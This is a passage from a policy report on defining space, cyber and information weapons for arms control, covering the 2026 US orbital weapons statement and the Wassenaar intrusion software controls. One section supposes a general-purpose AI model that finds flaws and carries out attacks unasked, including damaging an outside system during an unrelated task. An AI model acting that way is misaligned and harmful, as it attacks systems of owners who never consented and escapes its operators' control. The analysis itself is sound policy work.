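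Used alone, the location test would cover every satellite, including weather satellites, but not the ship-launched interceptor of 2008, the only object in the table that has destroyed a satellite. Drafters therefore combine location with another test. The PPWT adds purpose. Its combined test excludes the robotic arm and the communications satellite, but also Peresvet and the 2008 interceptor. The Golden Dome interceptor is the only object in the table that clearly meets the combined test. It is also the one the United States most wants to keep, so clearer wording would not remove the disagreement.

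The main difficulty with the purpose test is finding out what each owner intends. If everyone knew, the test would make few mistakes. Its main fault would be to exempt equipment such as the 2008 interceptor, which was not built to attack satellites but can be used against them. Krepon discusses inspecting satellites before launch, as President Eisenhower had proposed, but says that spacefaring states do not want outsiders examining sensitive payloads. Observers can infer something from a satellite's shape, position and behaviour, but Krepon thought it a stretch to expect states to agree on the purpose of an object that nobody had inspected.

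An effect test comes too late to prevent an attack, and its result can be wrong. The Secure World Foundation warns that if a satellite suddenly failed during a crisis, its owner might mistake a natural event or an onboard fault for the start of an attack.

The ABM Treaty covered equipment of any type that had been tested in the forbidden role. Applied to satellites, that rule would have covered the American interceptor after 2008 and every other interceptor of the same type, including those that the navy keeps for missile defence. The rule is easier to check than one based on a weapon's purpose, but it misses weapons that nobody has yet tested against a satellite. A Golden Dome interceptor would fall outside it as long as the United States tested it only against missiles, even though a satellite follows a predictable path and is usually the easier target.

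### The American statement of September 2026

All these tests assume that the owner will not admit to having a weapon, but the United States did so on 14 September 2026. Meink told a conference near Washington that the country had "on-orbit space control weapons" that could defend American forces against an adversary's hostile acts. He told the audience afterwards that the phrase was "very well thought out", and the Space Force repeated it in the headline of its report, *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026).

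He did not say how many weapons were in orbit or when they were launched, and he refused to discuss whether anyone had tested them, according to a defence reporter (Stassis, 2026). He also declined to name the type of weapon or explain the timing, saying that details would weaken the deterrent effect. The statement left unclear whether the targets are in space or on the ground. A Space Force spokesperson told ABC News that the weapons could serve both offensive and defensive purposes. In November Schiess still would not say what kind of weapon was in orbit.

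The term "space control" narrows the possibilities only slightly. Space Force doctrine divides space control into orbital, electromagnetic and cyberspace warfare, and NDTV Profit's *'Stop Military Build-Up In Space': China Warns US Over Orbital Weapons Deployment* (2026) cites a Space Force description that ranges from disruption to destruction. Samson's first guess was a jammer because American policy has for several years been to avoid attacks that create debris, as she and her colleague Almudena Azcárate Ortega explain in the Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Puts Its Orbital Weapons On The Record* calls the weapons "coorbital", a term that usually refers to satellites that manoeuvre close to a target and act on it. Both descriptions could be right, since a satellite might approach its target and then jam it.

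Samson told Smith that this was the first time any government official had publicly acknowledged a purpose-built weapon in space, as opposed to "a satellite with a counterspace capability". American officials had previously spoken of systems with counterspace potential.

The next day, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, urged the United States to stop expanding its military build-up in space and said China opposed any attempt to weaponise space, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026). The analyst Song Zhongping told the state-backed Global Times that Washington had moved from relying on ground-based systems to deploying weapons in orbit, and that others might have to respond, according to Military Times' *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026).

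Russia used the occasion to promote its own proposals. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova accused Washington of ignoring the catastrophic consequences of a war in orbit (Reuters in The Straits Times, *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences*, 2026). She also called the Western moratorium on anti-satellite missile tests hypocritical because it does not affect weapons the United States already has. The Polish news site Interia (2026) quotes her as saying that Moscow wants early talks on a binding ban on placing weapons in space. Russia would submit draft resolutions on the subject to the First Committee.

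Beijing and Moscow condemned the weapons in their replies but did not address what would make a device a weapon. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) thought a jammer was the most likely candidate, noted that the Outer Space Treaty does not forbid one, and said that such a device would intensify the dispute over what counts as a weapon in space. Samson and Azcárate Ortega agree that the treaty allows conventional weapons in orbit, although the UN Charter's limits on force still govern their use.

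Meink's statement establishes the purpose of the American devices, which is normally the hardest thing to establish. His emphasis on defence makes no difference under the PPWT, whose definition has no exception for defensive weapons. But nobody outside the US government can say which satellites he meant, so an inspector could not count them.

The statement also does not clarify what the term covers. If the device is a jammer, the United States has accepted that a weapon need not do lasting damage. If it is a craft that rams or grips its target, the statement does not show whether the United States considers jammers weapons. Meink gave no examples, whereas the American delegation in 1972 gave examples of what it meant by testing "in an ABM mode".

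His admission does make a placement ban harder to write. Unlike the Seabed Treaty, which applied to a seabed with no such weapons, a ban on weapons in orbit would now have to deal with some that are already there. The parties would need to identify those weapons before anyone could remove them.

A treaty that relied on owners' own descriptions would cover the American devices but miss the weapon that China reportedly tested in low orbit in late October 2026. Reuters reported the test on 1 December, and one of its four anonymous sources described a system that could attack a satellite with a missile or projectile. A Pentagon official called the event a "space weapon test", but Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, noted that it was unclear what China had tested. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of a test and would not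 say whether China has weapons in space. Asked about the report, President Trump replied that "we test weapons in space", according to Eurasia Review's *China Developing Space-Based Weapons That Threaten US National Security, Pentagon Says*.

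## Cyber weapon and information weapon

A cyber weapon is harder to track than a satellite that might be a weapon, because it may be only a few lines of code, which its owner can copy at no cost and keep on any laptop. Governments also disagree on the name. American and European lawyers usually write about "cyber weapons" and mean code that does damage. Russia and its partners write about "information weapons" and include ideas that spread through the same networks.

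In May 2016 Christopher Painter, then the US State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, told a Senate subcommittee, "I don't know what a cyber weapon is". According to Defense One's *Why WMD-like treaties are unlikely with cyber*, he explained that the same tool can be used to attack or protect a network, and that security researchers use malware in their defensive work. The US government therefore focused on effects rather than tools.

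### The parts of an attack

An attack on a computer system usually has four parts. The first is a vulnerability, a weakness that a programmer left by mistake or an insider planted. A vulnerability that the supplier does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the supplier has had no days to repair it. The second part is access, a way to reach the system, such as an internet connection or a memory stick that an employee plugs in. The third is an exploit, the code or technique that takes advantage of the vulnerability. The fourth is the payload, which is whatever runs once the attacker is inside.

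A spy, a saboteur and a security tester whom the owner has hired go through nearly the same steps.

| Part | Spy | Hired tester | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Finds one and keeps it secret | Finds one and reports it | Finds one and keeps it secret |
| Access | Without permission | With the owner's permission | Without permission |
| Exploit | Breaks in | Breaks in | Breaks in |
| Payload | Copies files | Shows what an intruder could do, then stops | Deletes files or breaks machines |

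Lin argues in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* that only the payload determines whether an intrusion is destructive. The victim usually finds the break-in first and cannot tell what will follow. The payload may lie idle for months, and its owner may be able to replace it remotely. Sometimes a human intruder types the commands, so there is no payload code. The payload of ZeuS, a family of programs popular with criminals, intercepts banking transactions while the computer keeps working normally.

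In *Easier Said Than Done*, Brown and Metcalf (2014), two American military lawyers who advised commanders on such operations, describe the same problem from the attacker's side. They write that the techniques of spying and attack are often identical and that spying usually has to come first. Often only intent separates an operation to collect intelligence from one to cause damage. They add that a break-in meant only for spying can itself disrupt a system, for example when the intruder disables a secure channel to push the target onto one that is easier to tap.

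Ordinary office software can also be used to spy or attack. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (Rogers, 2010), a paper for the US Air War College, gives the example of a remote-administration tool, which lets a technician manage computers across a network. Security companies treat some programs sold for this purpose as malware. Whoever controls such a tool can spy by copying a file or attack by making the machine fail. Since no treaty limits espionage, Rogers expected governments to classify any tool that can do both as an intelligence tool and so keep it out of a cyber arms treaty.

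### Definitions based on harm

The most widely quoted academic definition comes from Rid and McBurney (2012), in *Cyber-Weapons*. They define a cyber weapon as computer code used, or designed to be used, "with the aim of threatening or causing" harm, whether "physical, functional, or mental", to a structure, system or living being. Including functional harm is important because it covers a computer that stops working although nothing in it is broken. The definition excludes tools that only copy secrets, and an article on E-International Relations concludes that it therefore excludes economic espionage.

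Rid and McBurney also place the instruments of attack on a spectrum, with generic tools of low potential at one end and specific weapons of high potential at the other. They suggest that a more destructive weapon takes more money, intelligence and time to develop, and probably works against fewer targets.

The Tallinn Manual is a non-binding statement by a group of international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations. According to *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the second edition (2017) defines cyber weapons as cyber means of warfare "used, designed, or intended to be used" to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare* explains that the broader term, "cyber means of warfare", covers any device, material, instrument or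 software for conducting a cyber attack. The Manual's definition of cyber weapons sets a higher threshold of harm than Rid and McBurney's, because it omits mental harm and it is uncertain whether a loss of function counts as damage.

Military lawyers need a definition because Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be lawful. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own rules. A 2018 US Air Force instruction, quoted by CCDCOE, defines a "cyber capability" as any device, program or script "intended to deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate" an adversary's information, information systems or networks. The definition does not require physical damage, but its list of verbs does not include copying. An earlier version, from 2011, excluded espionage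 and the steps that make it possible outright. Brown and Metcalf call that exclusion "straightforward, but supported by no logical rationale", because an attacker takes the same steps.

Their own definition covers an object that someone designed, and developed or obtained, for "the primary purpose of killing, maiming, injuring, damaging or destroying". The word "primary" excludes most tools with several uses. The definition suits a lawyer who reviews one operation and can ask the commander what the object is for, but inspectors from another country would have no commander to ask.

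Some lawyers reject the category of cyber weapons. Biller and Schmitt (2019), in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, examined how accepted weapons cause damage and what they have in common. They concluded that cyber capabilities cannot logically be weapons or means of warfare, although an operation that uses them may be a method of warfare. They were disputing the premise of one of the leading definitions, in the Tallinn Manual, which Schmitt had edited two years earlier. If they are right, a treaty that banned "cyber weapons" would ban nothing. The distinction matters less for parties to the Protocol, because Article 36 also requires them to review methods of warfare.

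### The Russian term and the 2009 agreement

Russia brought the term "information weapon" to the United Nations in 1998. In *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, Lavrov (1998) forwarded a letter from Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov, who warned that the effect of such weapons "may be comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction". In the attached draft resolution, Russia asked states how they would define the term and whether they favoured a ban on "particularly dangerous forms". Ivanov described information war as one country damaging another's information resources and systems while protecting its own, and did not mention propaganda or public opinion.

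Eleven years later the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, then made up of Russia, China and four Central Asian states, adopted a wider definition. Its *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, signed in Yekaterinburg in June 2009, defines information weapons as "information technologies, tools and methods used for the purpose of information warfare". The agreement defines information war as a confrontation between states that aims to damage information systems and critical structures, undermine political, economic and social systems, or force a government into decisions that suit its opponent. The aims also include "psychologically manipulating masses of the population to destabilize society and the State".

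That last aim extends the definition to content, so a television broadcast or social media campaign can be an information weapon even if every computer involved works normally. UNIDIR's *Confronting Cyberconflict* describes the agreement's definition of information war as the only treaty definition in the field.

The agreement's definition of information weapons does not exclude harmful content, though other parts of the text could support a narrower reading. The agreement lists harmful content as a separate threat, and its description of the threat from information weapons concerns paralysed governments and disabled air and missile defences. The entry on content is also broad, covering information that distorts the picture of a state's political system or harms its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment".

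In September 2011 Russia published a draft treaty for all states, the *Concept of a Convention on International Information Security*. It changed "used" to "intended for use", so the definition depended on purpose. Parties would have had to act to limit the spread of information weapons "and the technology for their creation". Taken literally, this would cover television studios if a broadcast can be a weapon. The draft also gave states a right and duty to act against "untruthful or distorted messages" that they could consider interference in their internal affairs.

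Western governments object mainly to how a state could use such a rule at home. The United Kingdom (2013) told the UN that it preferred the term "cybersecurity", meaning protection of the confidentiality, availability and integrity of information. It refused to recognise the term "information security" when used as part of a doctrine that treats information itself as a threat, because governments could use that doctrine to justify restricting expression more than human rights agreements allow. It repeated this position in 2017.

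Giles (2012), in *Russia's Public Stance on Cyberspace Issues*, summarises the division as one between hostile code, which both sides consider a threat, and hostile content, which Western states generally discount. He notes that under the 2011 draft, a party would have had to ensure that material on its networks was lawful at home and inoffensive to every other party, or face accusations of permitting hostile activity.

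Within months, Russians were protesting against the results of the December 2011 parliamentary elections, and Giles reports that the authorities attributed the protests at least partly to an information campaign from abroad. Under the Russian wording, a foreign website that carried allegations of electoral fraud could be a weapon if its publisher, acting for a state, meant to destabilise Russia. The accusing government would decide what the publisher meant. Chemical weapons inspectors can check a declared purpose against the quantity of a chemical in storage, but a news report has nothing comparable to measure.

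This is a good objection, and it would hold even if foreign propaganda did real harm. Rid and McBurney include mental harm in their definition, but only when code causes it. Western governments have also complained about Russian disinformation in their elections.

Russia later dropped the term "information weapon" from its treaty proposal. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press-release on the Concept of the UN Convention on International Information Security* (2023) records that Russia submitted a new text in May 2023 with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria as co-sponsors. The Russian Federation's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations* contains neither the term nor a list of definitions. It still lists the spread of information harmful to a state's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" as a threat. The Western objection therefore applies to the new text almost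 unchanged, although it can no longer be attributed to the definition of a weapon.

The 2023 text also lists attack tools that anyone can download, and instructions for using them, as threats. That would cover much of what security researchers publish to help others test their own systems.

### The definitions applied to six cases

Helene Pleil, a researcher at the Digital Society Institute in Berlin, reviewed the literature and interviewed experts with colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt. She summarised the results in 2024 in *Don't sanction cyberweapons*, which describes cyber weapons as data and knowledge that someone could use to compromise the "integrity, availability, or confidentiality" of a computer system without its owner's consent. This is a capability test, and because it includes confidentiality, it also covers spying. Pleil offers it as a working description,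 not as treaty wording.

The table applies her description and the main definitions to five familiar cases and one hypothetical case, a general-purpose AI model that can carry out attacks.

| Case | Rid and McBurney | Tallinn Manual | US Air Force, 2018 | Information weapon, 2009 | Pleil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon, if a state launched it | Weapon |
| NotPetya | Weapon | Disputed | Weapon | Weapon, if a state launched it | Weapon |
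| Stolen passwords | Not code | Doubtful | Not a device or program | If used in information war | Weapon |
| Undisclosed vulnerability | No | No | No | Unclear | Weapon, as knowledge |
| Commercial testing tool | If used to harm | If used to damage | If meant for an adversary | If used in information war | Weapon |
| General-purpose AI model | If used to harm | If used to damage | If meant for an adversary | If used in information war | Weapon |

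**Stuxnet** is the easy case. This program, which most observers attribute to the United States and possibly Israel, spread on memory sticks and through local networks until it reached the computers that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges. It then made the centrifuges speed up and slow down abruptly while it sent normal readings to the operators. Lin puts the loss at about a thousand centrifuges. As it spread, it infected more than 100,000 other computers without damaging them, according to The Register (2012). An inspector who judged it by its effect on one of those machines would have called it harmless. It also mapped networks and reported back, so it carried out both espionage and sabotage.

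Stuxnet is not typical of cyber operations. Brown and Metcalf point out that most cause no physical damage, so a definition that works for Stuxnet may not cover them.

NotPetya spread in June 2017 from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and disabled computers at companies around the world. It demanded a ransom, but paying did not bring the data back, which shows how easily an attacker can disguise a purpose. Western governments blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility. Under the Tallinn Manual, whether NotPetya counts as a cyber weapon depends largely on whether deleting data damages an "object". Biller and Schmitt report that lawyers still disagree about this. Rid and McBurney's definition avoids the question by including functional harm.

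Stolen passwords fall outside Rid and McBurney's definition because they are not code, and outside the Air Force's because they are neither a device nor a program. Yet an intruder with an administrator's password can shut down a system by hand and may need no exploit. A ban on cyber weapons under either definition would not cover this kind of attack. The 2009 agreement does cover it because it includes "methods", but a definition that broad also covers almost everything else.

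**An undisclosed vulnerability** is a flaw in every copy of somebody else's product. The person who discovers it can write an exploit or tell the supplier. Burgers and Robinson note in *Keep Dreaming* (2018) that research on such flaws both improves weapons and strengthens defences. Only Pleil's description clearly includes knowledge of a flaw, and a treaty that banned such knowledge would also ban finding flaws to repair them.

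A commercial security-testing tool contains exploits and payloads so that buyers can see whether an intruder could get into their systems. It is not designed as a weapon, but Rid and McBurney's definition also covers how code is "used", so the tool becomes a weapon when a criminal attacks with it and stops being one when a bank's security team runs the same copy. A customs officer or inspector could not tell which it was by looking at the software. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, tried to define one category of such code by its functions.

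The table shows the same trade-off as the space weapon drafts. Definitions based on purpose exclude the testing tool but depend on intentions, while Pleil's capability test covers all six cases along with the defenders' own equipment. Some experts whom Pleil and her colleagues interviewed doubted that cyber weapons exist, because "weapon" suggests physical force. Stuxnet is a strong but unusual counterexample.

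Pleil lists further obstacles. Governments can ban landmines but not memory sticks and computers. Inspectors can't count code as they count missiles, or be sure that a deleted program has no backup. The tools also change faster than negotiators can write rules. She concludes that states should prohibit harmful acts, building on the voluntary UN norms for state behaviour. Her interviews show that specialists find the term "cyber weapon" unhelpful, but can't show whether governments would accept a narrower definition, such as code built to destroy industrial equipment.

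### A model that can carry out attacks

Suppose a company trains an AI model for general work, such as answering questions and writing programs. The model can also find a vulnerability in a computer system, write an exploit for it and carry out the rest of an attack without further instructions. Negotiators would have to decide whether the model itself is a weapon.

The model is a cyber weapon if the term is defined by capability. Pleil's description covers it because someone could use it to compromise a system without the owner's consent. But a bank could also use the model to find and repair flaws in its own network, so a ban based on capability would deprive defenders of it too.

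Another argument for calling such a model a weapon is that it can choose its own steps and do the work of the payload, as Lin's human intruder does at the keyboard, whereas a testing tool contains exploits that somebody has already written. Unlike a human intruder, the model is also software, so it can be copied, sold or stolen.

Under the purpose definitions, however, the model is no more a weapon than the testing tool is, because the company built it for general work. A version trained and sold for breaking into networks would probably meet Rid and McBurney's definition. The general model would also meet it while a military unit was using it against a power station.

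An attack that nobody requested would be harder to classify. If a model damaged an outside system while doing another task, the harm could be as great as a saboteur's. But Rid and McBurney's definition requires an aim, and no person would have had one, so under that definition no one would have used a weapon. An effects test like Painter's would cover the event, but only after it had happened.

The company might also add filters that block requests for help with an attack. A treaty covering the model would then have to specify whether it controlled the trained model alone or the model together with its safeguards. Controlling the model alone seems sounder, since a thief could copy it without the filters, but this would restrict software that people also use for other work.

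An AI model that supplies the expertise to build cyber weapons is probably more like a production plant than a shell or a missile. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate category for plants that make chemical weapons, and a similar category might matter for code. Rid and McBurney hypothesized that the most destructive cyber weapons would remain scarce as long as they demanded so much expertise and time. Such a model could make them less scarce without being a weapon itself. But negotiators would first have to agree on what to measure, since a model's output can't be measured in tonnes like a chemical plant's.

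## Intrusion software, a definition that states agreed

Governments have agreed on a definition of attack code once, in the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export rules for arms and dual-use technology. One list covers munitions and the other covers dual-use goods, and each member requires its companies to get a licence before exporting anything on them.

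The group dates from 1996 and replaced a Cold War committee in which any member could veto another's sales to the Soviet bloc. According to the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, the new group dropped that veto. Members need consensus to change the lists, but each government decides alone whether to grant a licence, and none can compel another to comply. A government therefore risked little by accepting a new entry, because it could still approve any sale.

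The members acted in 2013, after revelations that repressive governments were using digital surveillance tools, some from European companies, against journalists and activists. The new controls targeted products such as those of FinFisher and Hacking Team, according to the digital rights group Access Now. Both companies developed software for remote access to computers and phones. The law site Just Security reports that FinFisher's parent company marketed the tool to secret police agencies, telling them it used security lapses in software updates to install spyware covertly.

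France and the United Kingdom proposed the controls. The free-expression network IFEX reported that the British text referred to "offensive cyber tools". The members agreed on "intrusion software", a term IFEX thought echoed the spyware sellers' own advertising.

### How the 2013 definition worked

A program had to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it had to be "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools", or to "defeat protective countermeasures", on a computer or a network-capable device such as a phone. Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls, according to the technical notes in blog.cyberwar.nl's *"Intrusion software" now export-controlled as "dual-use" under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013). Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated part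 of the machine.

The program also had to extract data from the device, alter data on it, or change "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the device would run instructions from outside. The members excluded debuggers, software that protects copyright, and programs that owners install to find lost equipment.

Unlike Rid and McBurney's definition of a cyber weapon, the two conditions don't refer to harm or the user's aim, so programs used by spies, saboteurs and hired testers can all qualify.

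The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement listed systems and software "for the generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. They also listed the "technology", meaning technical know-how in export law, for developing intrusion software. They did not list intrusion software itself. John King, a British export official, explained in the Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017) that each instance is different, and that anyone whose computer or phone was infected could break export law by taking the device abroad.

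A police force that buys commercial spyware gets a control system that prepares the malicious code, sends it to a suspect's phone and then gives it orders. Only the control system needs a licence, not the code on the phone. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explained this to worried researchers. Access Now blamed some of the confusion on the definition being separate from the list of controlled items, since a reader who saw only the definition would think it banned far more than it did.

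The same 2013 amendment covered systems that monitor internet traffic, but the drafters kept this entry narrow by requiring several features at once. A system must work on a network that carries the traffic of a whole city or country. It must also analyse, extract and index the content, search it by personal details such as a name or phone number, and map people's relationships. A firewall lacks several of these features, so its maker needs no licence under this entry.

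### The American draft and its critics

The European Union adopted the intrusion software wording verbatim in October 2014. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, published a draft rule in 2015. In *Arms Control 2.0*, an article he wrote as a law student, Mulbry (2021) counts more than 264 comments on the draft from companies, trade associations and members of Congress.

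Researchers objected most to the control on know-how. Someone who finds a flaw in a product usually has to show the manufacturer how an attacker could exploit it, often with a working demonstration. If the manufacturer is abroad, sending that explanation exports know-how for developing intrusion software, so the researcher would have to wait for a licence while the flaw stayed open. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* adds that the control would have covered programs that search for vulnerabilities automatically.

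Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye complained about the definition. Their products "hook" into a computer's other programs, changing how those programs run in order to inspect them, which appears to meet the second condition. The complaint overlooked that intrusion software was not itself on the list. It has more force when applied to the servers that deliver and update an antivirus product, because if the product counts as intrusion software, those servers deliver intrusion software.

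The complaint about testing tools was accurate, and the members meant the entry to cover them. King's slides give commercial penetration-testing software, which companies use to attack their own networks, as an example of a controlled item. Commercial testing tools and police spyware both deliver intrusion software and send it commands, so a definition based on function cannot distinguish them.

The slides also list bug bounty reports, which researchers submit to companies that pay them for finding flaws, among the items that members did not control. But the text at the time contained no such exception, and American officials had indicated that they might use the controls to regulate the trade in zero-days. British and American officials read the same words differently. The Stimson Center attributes some of the controversy to a lack of consultation with technical experts, and possibly to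 poor coordination between the American departments that negotiated the entry and those that had to apply it.

BIS tried to clarify the draft with 32 answers to frequently asked questions, which provoked more objections. According to *Cyber surveillance* (2018), by the American law firm Covington, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry representatives in 2016 that the United States would not implement the controls and would ask the other members to delete them. Deletion required consensus, and the members instead kept the controls and rewrote parts of them.

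### The words that changed

By July 2017 the states had replaced "operation or delivery of, or communication with" with "command and control or delivery of". The old wording was very broad. A laboratory that runs a captured virus to study it is operating intrusion software, and a defensive program that exchanges signals with the virus is communicating with it. "Command and control" means sending instructions to code on someone's machine, which is the main function of a spyware system.

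The more important change, made in December 2017, concerned know-how. The members added a note that the technology entries "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'", as quoted in The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). They defined vulnerability disclosure as communicating about a flaw, or analysing it, with people or organisations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". Incident response covers the exchange of information needed to deal with an attack. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability specialist who took part in the talks as a technical expert, welcomed the result in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*.

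The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) also records a new exemption in the software entry for programs that only deliver updates. The system's owner or administrator must authorise the updates, and the updated product must not itself be intrusion software. The exemption solved most of the problem for antivirus companies.

The members kept the definition of intrusion software but narrowed the controls that refer to it. They also made the control of know-how depend on why it is shared, so an explanation of a flaw is exempt when a researcher sends it to the manufacturer for repair, but the same explanation is controlled when the researcher sells it to a broker.

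The table applies the amended entries to some common items.

| Item | Controlled? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System that installs and directs police spyware | Yes | Delivers and commands intrusion software |
| Commercial penetration-testing tool | Yes | Does the same |
| Testing tool that anyone may copy and share | No | Exempt as "in the public domain" |
| Spyware on a victim's phone | No | Intrusion software itself is not listed |
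| Unpublished explanation of an exploit, sent to the manufacturer for repair | No | Vulnerability disclosure |
| The same explanation, sold to a broker | Yes | Know-how for developing intrusion software |
| Program that only floods a website with traffic | No | Neither evades defences nor alters the target |
| Stolen passwords | No | Not software |

The United States brought the controls into force in 2022, more than eight years after the members had agreed on them. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) describes a standing permission that exempts many exporters from applying for a licence. It covers sales to banks, insurers, hospitals and the subsidiaries of American companies in any country not under embargo. It generally does not cover sales to governments in several listed groups of countries, and in the groups of most concern it covers sales to other private customers only for vulnerability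 disclosure or incident response.

An exporter also loses the permission if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the item to affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of information without the owner's authorisation. Pleil's description of cyber weapons applies the same three properties to what a tool could do, whereas BIS applies them to what the seller knows about the buyer. An exporter can therefore sell a testing tool to a bank without a licence, but not to a buyer it knows will use the tool to break into other people's systems.

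Under the American rule, a seller may be able to export an exploit without a licence but need one to explain to the buyer how to write it. BIS does not treat a finished, unpublished exploit as a controlled item under these entries, although a military one may fall under separate munitions rules. It does control know-how for writing exploits, unless the exporter shares it for disclosure or incident response.

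### Effects on the trade

Some early evidence suggests that the 2013 entry influenced sellers. VUPEN, a French seller of zero-day exploits and a known supplier to the US National Security Agency, announced that it would sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries. Just Security reported that the company gave the Wassenaar changes as its reason. This was the company's own account, and it does not show that any particular customer was unable to obtain exploits.

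A listed item may still reach a repressive government if officials grant the licence. Mulbry cites the British company BAE Systems, which sold surveillance technology to Saudi Arabia and other states. The company replied that all its transfers had complied with Danish export law. Mulbry concedes that nobody can establish whether the company's software led to the disappearance of Saudi activists. The Wassenaar criteria concern national security and do not require governments to consider human rights. In 2021, however, the European Union gave human rights a role in its own export rules for surveillance tools.

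Outsiders cannot easily count refusals either, because members share their reports only with one another. The Stimson Center cites a 2015 Stanford thesis that found no clear evidence that the Arrangement had changed the arms trade. But the thesis covered conventional weapons, so it is little evidence about software.

Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its law automatically adopts all the group's controls, according to the Stimson Center. Mulbry's description of exports from non-members such as China and Israel as "unregulated" is therefore too strong for Israel. However, Israel grants its own licences, and it eased its rules on cyber exports despite international criticism. A Chinese company can sell an intrusion system abroad without breaking any commitment to the group.

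Sellers also use intermediaries. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), a journalist's article, summarises an Atlantic Council study of a market with more than 500 entities in over 40 countries. According to the study, the Israeli spyware company QuaDream set up a reseller, InReach Technologies, in 2017 to promote its product outside Israel and get round the European Union's export controls. In 2021 Bangladesh obtained a product from the Intellexa group, which makes Predator spyware, through intermediaries including a reseller and a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands. The definition covered these products, but the companies routed the sales around the places that enforced it.

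New spyware suppliers are emerging in India, alongside established ones in Malaysia and Singapore. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market* attributes this partly to tighter regulation elsewhere, particularly in Europe. If so, the controls have raised costs for some sellers while moving part of the trade to places they don't cover. The market's growth does not by itself show that the controls failed, since nobody knows how large the market would be without them.

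The list is also hard to extend. The United States has accused Russia, a member, of blocking proposals on quantum technology since 2022. Switzerland proposed controls on another cyber-surveillance tool in early 2024, but experts doubted the members would agree.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France have since tried an approach that does not need a list. In early 2024 they launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies, researchers and campaigners about "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities". The term covers spyware, vulnerabilities and hackers for hire, so it is much broader than intrusion software. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought such capabilities.

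The participants can use a broad term because their stated concern is the tools' spread and "irresponsible use", not the tools themselves. One police force may use a piece of spyware against a kidnapper under court supervision, and another may use the same product against a reporter. The process is meant to discourage only the second use, so nobody has to decide whether the product is a weapon.

In April 2025 the participants adopted a voluntary code of practice for states, which 27 countries have now signed. On 11 November 2026 they added guidelines for companies. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that governments ask companies that develop, sell or finance these tools to vet customers, build in safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους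 διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* adds that the guidelines cover resellers and investors and recommend contracts that forbid unapproved resale. These provisions address the gap that QuaDream and Intellexa used, at least for companies willing to follow the advice.

Only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. The guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalties, so any pressure to follow them has to come from governments as buyers and licensing authorities. Starks (2026) reported in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that human rights groups say the guidelines fall short.

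The dispute has moved from the word "weapon" to the word "irresponsible". According to *Británie a Francie představily první pravidla pro firmy obchodující s hackerskými nástroji*, in the Czech technology magazine Computertrends, the text does not question uses that states consider legitimate for national security, defence or fighting organised crime. A government that spies on its critics can usually claim one of those purposes. The process also leaves out tools that governments build for themselves. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, argues that the process "encourages, recognizes, and anticipates further spyware use".

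Alexandra Paulus, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, replies that a small group with a narrow aim can achieve more than a large one, and that drafting the state code started new debates inside governments. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* cites a study by the Ukrainian parliament and a Ukrainian research body that found little evidence of changed behaviour among signatories of the state code. The guidelines for companies are too new to judge.

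### Proposals for a better list

Mulbry would keep the list but make it more exact. He contrasts its vague wording on software with entries that specify materials by wavelength and machine parts by fractions of a degree. His example of vague wording comes from the entry on breaking encryption, not the one on intrusion software, but the contrast applies to both.

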